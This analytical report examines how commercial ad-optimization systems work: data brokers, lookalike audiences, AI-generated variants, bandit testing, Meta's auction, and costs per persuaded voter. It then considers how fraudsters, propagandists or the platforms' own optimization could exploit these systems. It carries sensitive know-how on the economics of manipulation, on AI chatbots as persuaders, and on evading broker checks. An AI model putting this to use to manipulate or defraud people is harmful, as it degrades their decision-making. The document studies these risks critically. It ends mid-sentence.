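# Commercial Engagement Optimization as Infrastructure for AI Manipulation

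## How commercial persuasion systems work

Online advertising means paying to place messages in front of people on websites, apps and social networks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) cites a forecast of $513 billion in worldwide spending for 2025. Over about twenty years, companies that sell this space, including Meta, Google, Amazon and TikTok, have built systems that record what people do, sort them into groups, test messages on them and deliver whichever message draws the most response. These systems are built to persuade, which means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Most advertisers want people to do things like buy shampoo or install a game, but people with worse aims can use the same systems. Generative AI, which produces text, images and video on request, now does a growing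 share of the work.

An example campaign shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a small company sells a budgeting app by monthly subscription and wants more subscribers. It decides to advertise on Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta.

### Data and profiles

An advertiser starts with a list of its existing customers, and Meta starts with a record of what its own users watch, click and post. Data brokers, which collect personal data, usually without dealing with the people concerned, and sell or license it, can add missing information. Identity firms such as LiveRamp and Experian link devices, identifiers and behavior to one person or household. This description comes from *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a report on marketing to children and teenagers by the Center for Digital Democracy, an American advocacy group that campaigns for tighter rules. The report's account of the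 harm is therefore one side of a dispute, but its description of the systems is easier to rely on because much of it rests on the companies' own documents.

In April 2021, a change to Apple's iPhone software removed most of the identifiers that Meta had used to follow people from an ad to a purchase. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press guide, traces Meta's present system to that change. Meta used statistical modelling to make up for the lost data. Advertisers also began to send sales records from their own servers straight to Meta's, which a browser's privacy settings do little to block, as Kopp points out. So the budgeting company reports each new subscriber to Meta.

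Software then turns the records into predictions about people. An audience segment is a group of people who share traits or behavior and whom advertisers can target together. Oracle, which left the advertising business in 2024, marketed segments with names like "Teen Buyers" and "Dieting & Weight Loss". A lookalike audience doesn't need a label, because the advertiser supplies a list of people and the platform selects others who resemble them. Kopp observes that if the people on the list behave like teenagers, the result will be an audience of teenagers, even though the advertiser never specified an age. Likewise, if many of the app's subscribers joined after a run of overdraft fees, the lookalike audience will include many people who are short of money, even though the advertiser didn't ask for them.

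Generative AI adds conversation as a source of data. People confide in chatbots, and a chatbot could prompt them for details that help with targeting, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), which reports on research by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads they see.

### Audience and variants

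*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) lists three decisions a Facebook advertiser traditionally made: the objective, the audience and the creative, meaning the ad's text and images. The objective may be engagement, which is measurable response to content, such as clicks, watch time, replies or return visits. Or it may be conversion, which is the action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase, a payment or, for the budgeting company, a sign-up.

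Meta has largely taken over the choice of audience. Under its Advantage+ settings, the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some material, and the software determines who sees which version, where and at what price. Rijo explains that anything the advertiser enters about the audience counts only as a suggestion, with location and minimum age as the practical hard limits. In June 2026 Meta announced an "end-to-end" suite that requires only context and guidance from advertisers, according to Hale's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026). Meio & Mensagem's *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026) reported from Brazil that by October advertisers could set up a campaign by chatting and describe an audience in ordinary language. Advertisers used to have to learn how to find the right people or hire someone who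 knew how, but Meta's software now does this for them.

The company then needs an ad. Advertisers test variants, which are different versions of a message, image or product feature, against each other. In an A/B test, they show variants to randomly chosen groups and compare the results. A language model can write as many variants as the company asks for, and Kopp cites agencies whose campaigns once needed a handful of versions and now need a thousand or more. But the company has a limited number of people to test them on. If it spreads 1,000 variants over 100,000 viewers, each variant gets 100 views. If one viewer in a hundred clicks, each variant gets about one click, which is too few to show which variant works best.

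A bandit algorithm eases this problem by continuing to test variants while sending more people to those that have done best so far. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe a full round at Meta that began with promotional emails written by people. A language model proposed alternatives, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the account's past experiments ranked them, and the language model used the ranking to write a second set. After human review, 40 of the AI versions and 10 human ones went to 5.1 million recipients in three batches. In the first batch, every version got an equal share. After that, each version's share equalled the probability, given the results so far, that it was the best of the fifty.

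The best AI version got 45.1% more opens than the best human one, but this overstates how well the AI writes. Only 22 of the 50 versions beat the average human email, and at least two of those were written by humans, so at least half of the AI versions did no better than the average human one. The version the ranking model rated highest finished 43rd. The gain came from generating many versions and testing them. In a simulation that Lee and colleagues based on these results, about 10,000 sends were enough, with high probability, to find a version that beat the best human one. Splitting the sends evenly among the versions would have found one just as reliably, but the bandit sent the weaker versions to fewer people.

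The company can also personalize the ad, changing it to fit the individual or segment that receives it. In politics, this is often called microtargeting. The food company Mondelez already runs a chocolate video whose background changes with the viewer. Teeny says in Kellogg Insight that, for now, AI helps advertisers more with targeting people than with tailoring messages.

### Auction, delivery and results

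Each time a Facebook user has a free ad slot, Meta holds an auction among the advertisers who want that person. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) gives the published formula:

Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants. Ad quality is a score that draws on user feedback and the ad's text and image. In an invented example, the budgeting company bids $30 per sign-up and Meta predicts that one viewer in 200 will sign up, which gives 30 × 0.005 = 0.15. A rival bids $50, but Meta expects one sign-up in 500, which gives 0.10. If the quality scores are equal, the budgeting ad wins despite its lower bid.

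Advertisers pay less for attention when their ads draw more response, whether people respond because the app is good or because the ad frightened them. Only the quality score could counteract this.

The auction is part of delivery optimization, in which a platform automatically chooses who sees an ad by predicting who will respond. An advertiser's budget rarely covers everyone in the chosen audience, so Facebook picks among them. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) explains that this choice serves the platform's own goals, such as time spent on the site, as well as the advertiser's. Ali and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found that Facebook's delivery skewed job and housing ads by gender and race because of the platform's optimization, not the advertisers' targeting.

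After a month, the company sees that many people who saw the ad subscribed, but some of them might have subscribed anyway. Gordon and colleagues analyzed 663 randomized experiments by large Facebook advertisers in the United States, in which some users could not see the ad. They measured lift, the relative increase that the ad caused. The median lift was 29% for early steps such as page views, 18% for middle steps such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and 5% for purchases. A 5% lift is small in absolute terms. If 2% of viewers would have subscribed without the ad, the ad raises that to 2.1%, a gain of 0.1 percentage points (pp), the unit for differences between percentages or positions on a 0–100 scale.

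They then tried to estimate the same effects without the experiments, using more than 5,000 facts about each user. The better of their two methods gave median lifts of 83%, 58% and 24%. The delivery system had picked people who were already likely to respond, and the methods could not correct for this. A high response rate among people who saw a message is therefore weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind, whether it came from a retailer or a propagandist.

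The results feed the next round. Jiang and colleagues collected pairs of past Facebook ads that differed only in their text and used the click rates to train a model that scores ad copy. They then adjusted a language model to write text that maximizes

score − β × (distance from the original model) − α × length

where α and β are weights that keep the text short and stop the model from drifting too far. In a 10-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those who got the adjusted model had click-through rates 6.7% higher than those who got a model that merely imitated good ads. The researchers trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. The loop therefore improves whatever makes people click, which is some way from what makes them buy and further still from what does them good.

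Kopp divides the same circuit into six layers: data collection, profiling, targeting, creative generation, interaction, and measurement with feedback. The budgeting campaign matches these layers closely, with auction and delivery falling under targeting and the return of results sharing a layer with measurement. It lacks only the interaction layer, in which the system responds to the customer. In April 2026 the cosmetics brand Fenty Beauty launched an AI advisor on WhatsApp that asks about a customer's skin and recommends products, in a style that the brand likened to a text from a friend. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* why two-way conversation changes the risk: the software can adjust its approach to each reply, it can move someone by small steps over a long exchange, and humans read at most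 a small fraction of what it writes.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use the word more broadly, to include both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. The broader usage suits advertising better, because a click is recorded the same way whether rational persuasion or manipulation produced it.

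Suppose Meta shows the budgeting ad, which correctly says that the app warns users before their account runs out of money, at one in the morning to a woman whose rent payment has just bounced. The ad may be manipulative even though it is true. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation can work through someone's emotions without creating any false belief, and they count the timing of a message among the things that make people more susceptible. Whether the timing is manipulative here depends on why it works. If she signs up because she has just found out that she needs such an app, the timing gave her a relevant fact when she could use it. If she signs up because she is frightened and tired and would agree to anything that promised relief, the timing exploited a weakness.

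The delivery software uses only a predicted response rate, so nobody chose the hour for either reason. The ad might not count as manipulation under a definition that requires intent, such as the one El-Sayed and colleagues quote, "intentionally and covertly influencing" a person's decisions. Their own definition of manipulative AI output depends on how the output is likely to work on people, which seems the right test for software that has no intentions. A company could also try to run that test. If people who subscribe at one in the morning cancel far more often than people who subscribe at noon, the hour probably influenced them in a way that the reasons for subscribing did not.

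Suppose the ad falsely claims that nine in ten people in the woman's town save money every month, and she starts saving and is better off a year later. El-Sayed and colleagues still count this as manipulation because they distinguish between harm in the process of influence, which is damage to a person's ability to decide for herself, and harm in the outcome. A harmful outcome can also follow from a harmless process, as when good arguments persuade someone to cook a child a nutritious meal to which the child turns out to be allergic. El-Sayed and colleagues also cite the view that manipulation is wrong in itself but that other considerations can sometimes outweigh the wrong. On that view, the helpful lie would still be manipulation but might be justified.

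An advertiser cannot defend a lie by its good outcomes if it cannot see those outcomes. The lie may not have degraded this woman's decision-making, since it led her to a better decision. But the same ad goes out to a million people, and some of them will skip a prescription to keep up with thrifty neighbors the ad made up.

Messages often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence on exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session. An optimizer that counts responses will keep both tactics if both increase responses.

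### Three ways the system can serve harm

A harmful actor can buy the service. Someone who sells fake investments opens an advertising account, as the budgeting company did, and gets the same lookalike audiences, ad variants and auction. An influence operation, which is a coordinated and usually covert effort to shape opinion for a political or commercial client, can do the same. Automation helps these customers by doing work that would otherwise require expertise. It also keeps the platform between the advertiser and the audience, so Meta can inspect the ad, trace the payment and close the account. The platform is therefore a candidate chokepoint, meaning a stage that harmful users depend on, that few actors control and where someone could enforce a rule.

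A harmful actor can also build a copy from available parts. Much of the system that Lee and colleagues describe is public. The ranking model extends a small language model that anyone can download, the testing software is open source, and the main trial ran on email, which involves no ad auction. A newcomer lacks the archive of past experiments and a large audience that responds quickly, and Lee and colleagues warn that the conditions for their results may not hold for smaller advertisers. Still, their simulation used only about 10,000 sends, far fewer than a large company can make. Meta would not be able to block such a copy, so any control would have to come from whoever supplies the data, the models or the delivery.

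The operating company's own optimization can also turn manipulative without any outsider involved. Managers ask for more engagement and run tests to find what raises it. If that is loneliness or panic, the next version has more of it. Kopp argues that a system which measures emotional engagement or compulsive use will learn to produce them. Her argument, as presented, rests largely on how the optimization loop works, and whether deployed products behave this way is a separate factual question. The skewed job ads that Ali and colleagues found do show that optimization can produce an effect no advertiser chose. The company is the obvious place to intervene, but it also profits, so a rule would probably have to come from outside.

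How much any of this matters depends on cost. A fraudster has to write a message, find the people likely to fall for it, test versions and get people to look at it. Generative AI clearly makes the writing cheaper. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. If so, cheaper writing changes less than it seems to, unless the ad system also makes attention cheaper. The savings could matter much more to a five-person fraud ring than to a retailer with a marketing department, or the retailer could benefit more if the gains go mainly to those who already own the data. Judging the effect therefore requires evidence on which of these costs fall, by how much, and for whom.

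## Theory: what testing and targeting add to a message

### Reach, attention and effect

Anyone who pays to put a message in front of people, honest or not, finds that most of them ignore it. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps: a person first has to receive a message and only then can accept or reject it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply this to AI chatbots, and their reasoning comes down to one product:

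Total effect = people reached × share who pay attention × average effect on those who do

Researchers bought ads on Meta that invited people to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the ad, 73 (0.9%) typed at least two messages. In a survey experiment, a similar conversation had raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points a month later. If such an ad reached 130 million American adults, it would persuade 130 million × 0.0088 × 0.05, or about 57,000 people. This estimate is probably too high, because the paid survey participants were more willing to engage with the chatbot than the people who came through the ad.

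Because the three numbers multiply, doubling the 0.9% would raise the total as much as doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness, and may well be easier. But the numbers also affect each other. An alarming headline can double the share who pay attention and still leave the total unchanged, if the message has no effect on the extra people.

### What testing adds

Suppose the budgeting company from the earlier example has n variants of an ad. Their true effects differ, and for now assume that they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation s. Without a test, the company can expect only the average effect. With one, it gets a score for each variant, which is the true effect plus noise from the luck of who happened to see it. The test's reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences:

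ρ = s² ÷ (s² + noise²)

Noise spreads the scores more widely than the true effects, so their standard deviation is s ÷ √ρ. The highest of n scores lies on average m(n) standard deviations above the mean, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws and 1.54 for ten. The winner's score therefore beats the average by m(n) × s ÷ √ρ. Only a fraction ρ of that lead is real, so the company should multiply by ρ:

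Gain from testing = s × √ρ × m(n)

Suppose s is 1 pp, there are ten variants, and the outcome is a yes/no choice, with about half of people choosing yes. If 10,000 people see each variant, the noise is √(0.25 ÷ 10,000), or 0.5 pp, so ρ is 0.8 and the gain is about 1.4 pp. With 1,000 people per variant, the noise is 1.6 pp, ρ falls to 0.29, and the gain falls to about 0.8 pp, which is about 60% of the gain from the larger test.

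It also makes the winner look much better than it is. In the smaller test the winner's score is 2.9 pp above the average, three and a half times its real lead, so anyone who sells testing has a reason to quote the raw score. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes winning features as a mix of good ones and ones that got lucky draws, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

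Language models make variants nearly free, so it is tempting to raise n. But m(n) grows slowly. It is 2.5 for a hundred variants and 3.2 for a thousand. Meanwhile each variant gets fewer viewers. Here is the gain when a company splits 100,000 people evenly, with s still at 1 pp:

| Variants | People per variant | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.4 pp |
| 30 | 3,333 | 1.5 pp |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1.3 pp |
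| 1,000 | 100 | 0.6 pp |

A bandit algorithm would do better than the lower rows show. Even so, under these assumptions, a thousand variants are of little use to someone who has only 100,000 people to try them on.

The worked example's value of 1 pp for s is somewhat generous. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) estimated s for American campaign ads that survey participants watched. The corrected figures, from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, are 1.4 points for races in 2018, 0.5 for lower-level races in 2020 and 0.3 for the 2020 presidential race. The same errata estimate that effects outside a survey are about a hundredth of the size.

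Testing also reduces the gain, because some people in the test see the worse variant. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, model a company that tests two variants on part of its audience and sends the winner to everyone else. With equal test groups, their expression for the gain per person reduces to the formula above with n = 2. They estimated the spread of results from 2,101 website tests, then worked out that a site expecting 100,000 visitors should show each version to only 2,284 people. This plan captures 91% of what knowing the better page in advance would add over choosing at random, even though the site picks the worse page one time in ten. Those mistakes lose little because they happen mostly when the two pages are nearly equal.

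A conventional significance test would need 18,468 people per version and would leave the site with fewer clicks overall. Academic standards of proof are therefore a poor guide to who can profit from testing. A fraud ring can profit if its tests pick the better of two scripts more often than not, even if they don't prove which is better.

### When one variant is far better than the rest

*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that the effects of new ideas follow a bell curve, which would make extreme successes almost impossible. A distribution has fat tails if extreme values turn up much more often than the bell curve allows. When tails are thin, a small test rarely changes what a firm already believes about an idea, so a few large tests work best. When tails are very fat, most of the total gain comes from rare, large successes that even a small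 test can reveal, so the firm should test many ideas on fewer people each.

*A/B Testing* (2018), an early draft of the study, covers nearly 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, with about 19 million users each on average. The main outcome was the share of searches in which people found what they wanted. The typical change was tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the largest gain was 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations above the mean. A bell curve would almost never produce a gain that large. Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes the research as finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains.

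The formula cannot be applied here, because the estimated tails are so fat that the distribution has no finite standard deviation, s. The discount for luck changes too. Under the bell curve, every lead shrinks by the same fraction ρ, but under fat tails a firm should discount a small lead heavily, since it is probably luck, and a huge one hardly at all. The number of variants also matters much more. A rule of thumb from the statistics of extremes is that the best of n draws grows roughly as n^(1/α), where α measures how thin the tails are. At the value of about 1.3 that Azevedo and colleagues use for Bing, going from ten ideas to a thousand would raise the expected best about 35-fold, compared with twofold under the bell curve.

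If ads behaved like that, cheap AI variants would matter much more than the table suggests. There are reasons to doubt that they do. Bing's engineers proposed ideas that differed from one another, whereas a thousand rewrites of one ad by the same model may contain only a few dozen distinct ideas. Bing can also adopt every good idea, while an advertiser mostly wants the best ad. Azevedo and colleagues also warn against applying the result to smaller or newer products.

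Hewitt and colleagues found that political ads are commonly 50% more or less persuasive than average. That spread looks modest, though a standard deviation would not reveal a rare ad with a far larger effect. Fat tails seem more likely for clicks and payments than for votes, because a new angle can draw many times the usual response to an offer but can hardly change the votes of many times the usual number of partisans. This is a guess based on how these outcomes work, and the Bing data cannot settle it.

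### What targeting adds

Targeting a message means sending different variants to different audience segments. The gain from targeting is the average response when each segment gets its own best variant, minus the average response when everyone gets the variant that is best overall. Suppose the budgeting company has two equal-sized segments, people with irregular pay and people with steady pay, and two ads, one about overdraft warnings and one about saving for a holiday. The table gives invented effects on sign-ups, in percentage points.

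| Case | Ad | Irregular pay | Steady pay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes differ | Overdraft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tastes differ | Holiday | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Tastes agree | Overdraft | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Tastes agree | Holiday | 3 | 1 | 2 |

When the two segments prefer different ads, showing everyone the best single ad gains 2 percentage points and showing each segment its preferred ad gains 3, so targeting adds 1 point. Targeting the message adds nothing when the overdraft ad works best in both segments, even though the segments respond very differently.

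The data must also predict which segment each person belongs to. If the company guesses correctly with probability q, the gain in the first case is 2q − 1 percentage points, which is half a point at 75% accuracy and zero at 50%. A data broker's file can be large and accurate about many things but still useless here if nothing in it predicts which ad works better on a given person.

Even where the same message works best for everyone, data can help by choosing whom to reach. If the budget covers only half of the people, spending it all on those with irregular pay gives an effect of 4 percentage points instead of 3. Delivery optimization makes this choice, and for exploitation it may be a more worrying use of data than tailoring, because a swindler with one script doesn't need to tailor it if the system can find the people it works on.

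Splitting the audience also reduces the gain from testing. In the earlier example, testing ten variants with 1,000 viewers each gained 0.8 pp. If the company divides those viewers into ten segments and tests each one separately, every variant gets only 100 viewers per segment and the gain falls to 0.3 pp. The segments would have to differ a lot in how they respond to make up for that loss. This may partly explain why Ben Tappin and colleagues found, as MIT News reported, that targeting political messages on one attribute persuaded as well as targeting on several. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) designed an experiment to study such differences, showing some people ads at random to train a model that predicts who responds to which ad.

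### Clicks, beliefs and payments

So far the test has measured the thing that the sender wants. Usually it doesn't. Let r be the correlation, across variants, between the effect on clicks and the effect on belief. The variant that wins on clicks then moves belief by

r × s × √ρ × m(n)

where s is the spread of effects on belief and ρ is the reliability of the click test. In the ten-variant example, an r of 0.3 cuts the gain from 1.4 pp to 0.4 pp. At zero, testing adds nothing, and if the ads that draw clicks put people off the message, it makes things worse.

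A propagandist might still choose clicks, because they are plentiful and surveys are expensive. Surveying 1,000 people per variant gives a √ρ of 0.53, so a click test with almost no noise beats that survey whenever r is above 0.53. Clicks also provide information about attention, which is one of the three numbers in the total, but much less about what happens next.

*Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) shows the problem on a small scale. The researchers ran ads on X to change whom followers of misinformation accounts followed. The ads drew 296 clicks from 28,582 views (1.04%). The researchers lacked complete data on follows, so they could use clicks only as an upper limit on new follows, and they judged the ads ineffective.

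Companies with far more data also rely on measures that differ from the outcomes they care about. According to Azevedo and colleagues, Bing's engineers consider long-run use of the site more important than the short-run success rate, but they base most decisions on short-run figures because the long-run ones barely change. Feit and Berman had to assume that a website's profit is proportional to its clicks. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes marketers at a Fortune 500 company who ran more than a thousand ads in a year, using clicks and cost per click as intermediate measures toward revenue. How they divided their budget had almost no correlation with any of those measures. The marketers may have judged poorly, or large budgets may reach less responsive people.

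Platform tests add a distortion that a larger sample does not remove. *A/B Testing Caution*, a section of an online textbook, summarizes work by Michael Braun and Eric Schwartz on what happens when a platform's testing tool sends each variant to the users it expects to respond. The variants then reach different audiences, so the advertiser can't tell whether the words or the viewers made the difference. This may not matter to a seller who will keep using the same platform, since it is paying for the combination. But it can mislead someone who wants to know which argument changes minds, because the less persuasive argument can win the test.

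Fraud has no such gap, because the test records the payment the fraudster wants. So r is 1 and the full gain carries over. Suppose one person in 1,000 pays, the variants differ by a standard deviation of 0.03 pp, and 10,000 people see each of ten variants. The formula gives a gain of about 0.03 pp, so the same number of messages brings in about a third more victims. A ring with a tenth of the audience would gain much less, because each variant would get only about one payment and the ranking would be mostly luck.

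A company that profits from engagement is more like a fraudster than a propagandist, because the watch time it measures is also what it sells. Its tests don't measure what users think of the time they spent.

### Who pays for the system

The cost of a campaign to the person who runs it has three parts:

Cost = share of the system's fixed cost + variants × cost per variant + people reached × price per person

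The fixed cost of the data, the prediction models and the auction is enormous, but all advertisers share it. If a system cost $5 billion a year and ten million advertisers used it equally, each one's share would be $500. In practice they pay through the price of ads, so someone who spends $200 contributes almost nothing and gets the same software as a global brand. Advertisers also share what the platform learns. A newcomer with 1,000 viewers can't run a reliable test, but the platform already knows from everyone else's ads who tends to respond to what, so honest advertisers have in effect paid for most of the testing that a dishonest one needs.

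Generative AI has pushed the cost of each message variant close to zero, so the main expense is now getting people's attention. In the chatbot trial by Chen and colleagues, each conversation cost $3.68, of which the AI accounted for about $0.05, or just over 1%. Doubling the share of viewers who started a conversation would have cut the cost per conversation nearly in half.

Better software does not create more attention. If every advertiser's response rate doubles, each can afford to pay twice as much for an ad slot, and the auction price rises until much of the gain goes to the platform. A tool that everyone has therefore gives no advertiser a lasting edge. But it does close the gap between amateurs and professionals, which gives small harmful operators a capability they lacked.

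Fraudsters may also have an advantage in the ad auction. A company that sells a $30 product and spends $20 to make and deliver it can bid at most $10 for a sale. A fraudster who delivers nothing can bid almost $30. If their ads draw payments equally well, the fraudster wins the slot unless the platform's quality score or account review prevents it.

For political persuasion, the same economics favor whoever already has money, because a test costs the same whether the winning ad reaches one million people or a hundred million. If the 1.4 pp gain from the worked example were a hundred times smaller outside a survey, testing would persuade 140 extra people per million viewers. That is very little for a local group, but it amounts to 14,000 people for a campaign that reaches a hundred million. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments increase the influence of money in elections, and their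 simulations suggest that a campaign could sensibly spend more than a tenth of its media budget on testing.

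## Market evidence: what can be bought and what persuading one person costs

### Names for sale

An advertiser pays for most of the data it uses through the price of its ads and never learns who saw them. Someone who wants names, phone numbers and home addresses has to go to a data broker. *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (Sherman, Barton and colleagues, 2023) describes a year-long Duke University study, funded by the US Military Academy, of whether, and how easily, a foreign government could buy data on American soldiers. The team searched the websites of 533 brokers, contacted 12 and bought from three. For some purchases it used an American web address, and for others a .asia address and an internet connection in Singapore.

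| Broker | Buyer's web address | People on the list | What a record held besides name and home address | Price per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | American | 5,000 on active duty | Email, branch of service | $0.20 |
| 3 | American | 5,000 friends and relatives of personnel | Contact details | $0.20 |
| 3 | American | 15,000 personnel | Contact details, 15 health conditions | about $0.22 |
| 4 | American | 5,000 on active duty | Email, mobile number | $0.125 |
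| 6 | American | 4,951 on active duty | Politics, religion, net worth, credit rating | $0.213 |
| 3 | .asia | 5,000 personnel and veterans | Email, mobile number | $0.32 |
| 4 | .asia | 5,000 personnel and veterans | Mobile number, home value, interest in gambling | $0.12 |
| 6 | .asia | 5,048 personnel and veterans | Net worth, credit rating, religion, children's ages | $0.25 |

The eight purchases totaled about 50,000 records and cost roughly $10,400. Sensitive details added almost nothing to the price. Broker 6 charged 21 cents for a record with a soldier's credit rating and religion, while Broker 3 charged 20 cents for little more than an email address. Bulk orders cost far less per record. According to Axios' *Study* (2023), at least one broker offered data on more than 1.5 million service members for as little as a cent each, or about $15,000 in total.

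Brokers varied in how they checked the buyer. Two refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a "verified" company. A broker of location data would not sell records from around military sites but offered records from many other parts of the country. Broker 4 said it would have to verify the team's identity unless the team paid by wire instead of credit card, so the team wired the money and got the data. The transfer showed Duke's name, which may have reassured the broker. Sherman told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that other brokers asked for a sample of the buyer's marketing and then waived the requirement. Two wanted the team to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and another asked whether the team planned to publish research on the data.

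Most of these checks establish that the buyer is a business, or that it will keep quiet. A fraud ring can register a company and put up a website, and the broker still wouldn't know what the list is for. The researchers chose the 12 brokers themselves, so the results don't show how common lax selling is across the industry. That matters less because a harmful buyer needs only one careless seller. For the same reason, a voluntary standard adopted by most brokers would not stop such buyers.

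### Segments and locations

Data on civilians is for sale as well as data on soldiers. Sherman (2021), in *Data Brokers and Sensitive Data on U.S. Individuals*, examined ten major brokers and found them openly advertising data on Americans' political beliefs, demographic traits and real-time location.

Many firms rent out access to people without naming them. A 2021 spreadsheet from the advertising company Xandr, then owned by AT&T and later by Microsoft, listed the audience segments on its marketplace. Cracked Labs' *The Xandr File* says the researcher Wolfie Christl passed it to journalists. The Markup's *From “Heavy Purchasers” of Pregnancy Tests to the Depression-Prone* (2023) reports that it had 650,000 rows, each with the name and ID number of a segment and of the company that supplied the data. Advertisers could pay to reach the people in a segment, but the file listed no individuals.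 Microsoft removed the file after The Markup asked about it.

Two suppliers selling the same label would take up two rows, so the number of distinct labels may be well below 650,000. The file also has no column for price or accuracy. It is good evidence that someone offered a segment of depression-prone people, but weak evidence that the people in it were depressed.

Location data comes partly from the ad auctions. Meta runs its auctions internally, but many other websites and apps sell their ad space through real-time bidding, in which software sends a profile of the person's device to many potential bidders while the page loads. A company can collect those profiles without winning an auction, as an advertising watchdog explains in *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*, an investigation by the Committee to Protect Journalists. The profiles usually carry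 an advertising ID instead of a name, but a device that spends every night at one address is not hard to match to a person.

Recent samples of this data have been free. An American broker gave a journalist at the Belgian newspaper L'Echo two weeks of 2025 location data covering about a million devices and 100 million locations. The paper could identify people in it, including one of its own reporters. A German journalist who had let a weather app track him found himself in a similar sample. Another sample, reported in April 2026, showed the home and movements of an Egyptian journalist living in exile in Berlin. CPJ, which campaigns on behalf of journalists, also quotes a reporter who has covered the trade for years and says purchased data sometimes "isn't that good" and needs cleaning before it is useful.

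All of this concerns surveillance more than persuasion, since a record of where someone slept may be of little use in predicting which message will persuade them. But an impostor needs facts more than predictions. A caller who knows a soldier's unit, address and children's ages can sound like someone entitled to that information.

### What comes with the ad

A broker's list is an expensive starting point for someone who only wants to show people a message. Chen and colleagues reached 14,523 accounts for $199.74, or 1.4 cents each, when they advertised their chatbot on Meta. That price included choosing the people, running the auction and placing the ad. The Duke team paid 12 to 32 cents for each name and would still have had to pay for postage, calls or ads.

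The automation described earlier has lowered the skill required as well as the price, and Meta is not the only company automating. Microsoft folded Xandr into its main advertising business in 2025 and said that its AI-powered platforms would "make personalized advertising simple", as CPJ notes. Software now does more of the work of buying the audience segments once listed in a spreadsheet for professional buyers.

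A named list is worth its price when the buyer wants to phone, email or visit people without any platform seeing it. The buyer can also use the list for years, while an advertiser needs the platform's continued permission. Lists and ads therefore suit different harms, and a rule for one would not cover the other.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues went further than the price of attention and estimated the cost of persuading one voter. By this they mean one additional person who supports a policy some weeks after the message. Nobody in the study cast a vote. The arithmetic is simple:

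Cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ share of those people persuaded

For the chatbot, the share is the 5-point effect on support for an immigration policy described earlier. The researchers recruited people in three ways.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ads on Meta and a $1 gift card | $2.64 | $53 |
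| Prolific, a paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

A human-made video had about the same 5-point effect in the experiment, but participants had to watch it. The researchers assumed that an ad on YouTube would have only 1% of that effect, or 0.05 points. They priced the ad at $50 per 1,000 views, so the cost per persuaded voter is $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100. On these figures, the chatbot costs less per persuaded voter. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the study has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* with almost the same range, $48 to $75.

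The comparison depends heavily on that 1%. It came from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners, whose estimates of the surviving share ran from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues took the lowest answer and called the choice conservative. It is conservative about the power of ads, but in a contest between ads and chatbots it favors the chatbot, whose laboratory effect they did not discount at all. The price of $50 also favors the chatbot. It came from practitioners who had bought ads during the 2024 election, while Google's own figures are $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. Here is the cost per persuaded voter for an ad under different assumptions:

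| Price per 1,000 views | 1% of effect survives | 14% survives | 60% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $100 | $7.14 | $1.67 |
| $8.10 | $16.20 | $1.16 | $0.27 |
| $2.70 | $5.40 | $0.39 | $0.09 |

Ads cost more than the chatbot's $48 to $74 only in the top left cell. Switching to either the median expert's discount or Google's prices is enough to make ads cheaper.

There is a neater way to see how lopsided the comparison is. If the ad and the chatbot have the same effect in the laboratory, that effect cancels out, and only the prices and the surviving shares matter. The chatbot that people reach through Meta is cheaper than the $50 ad only if

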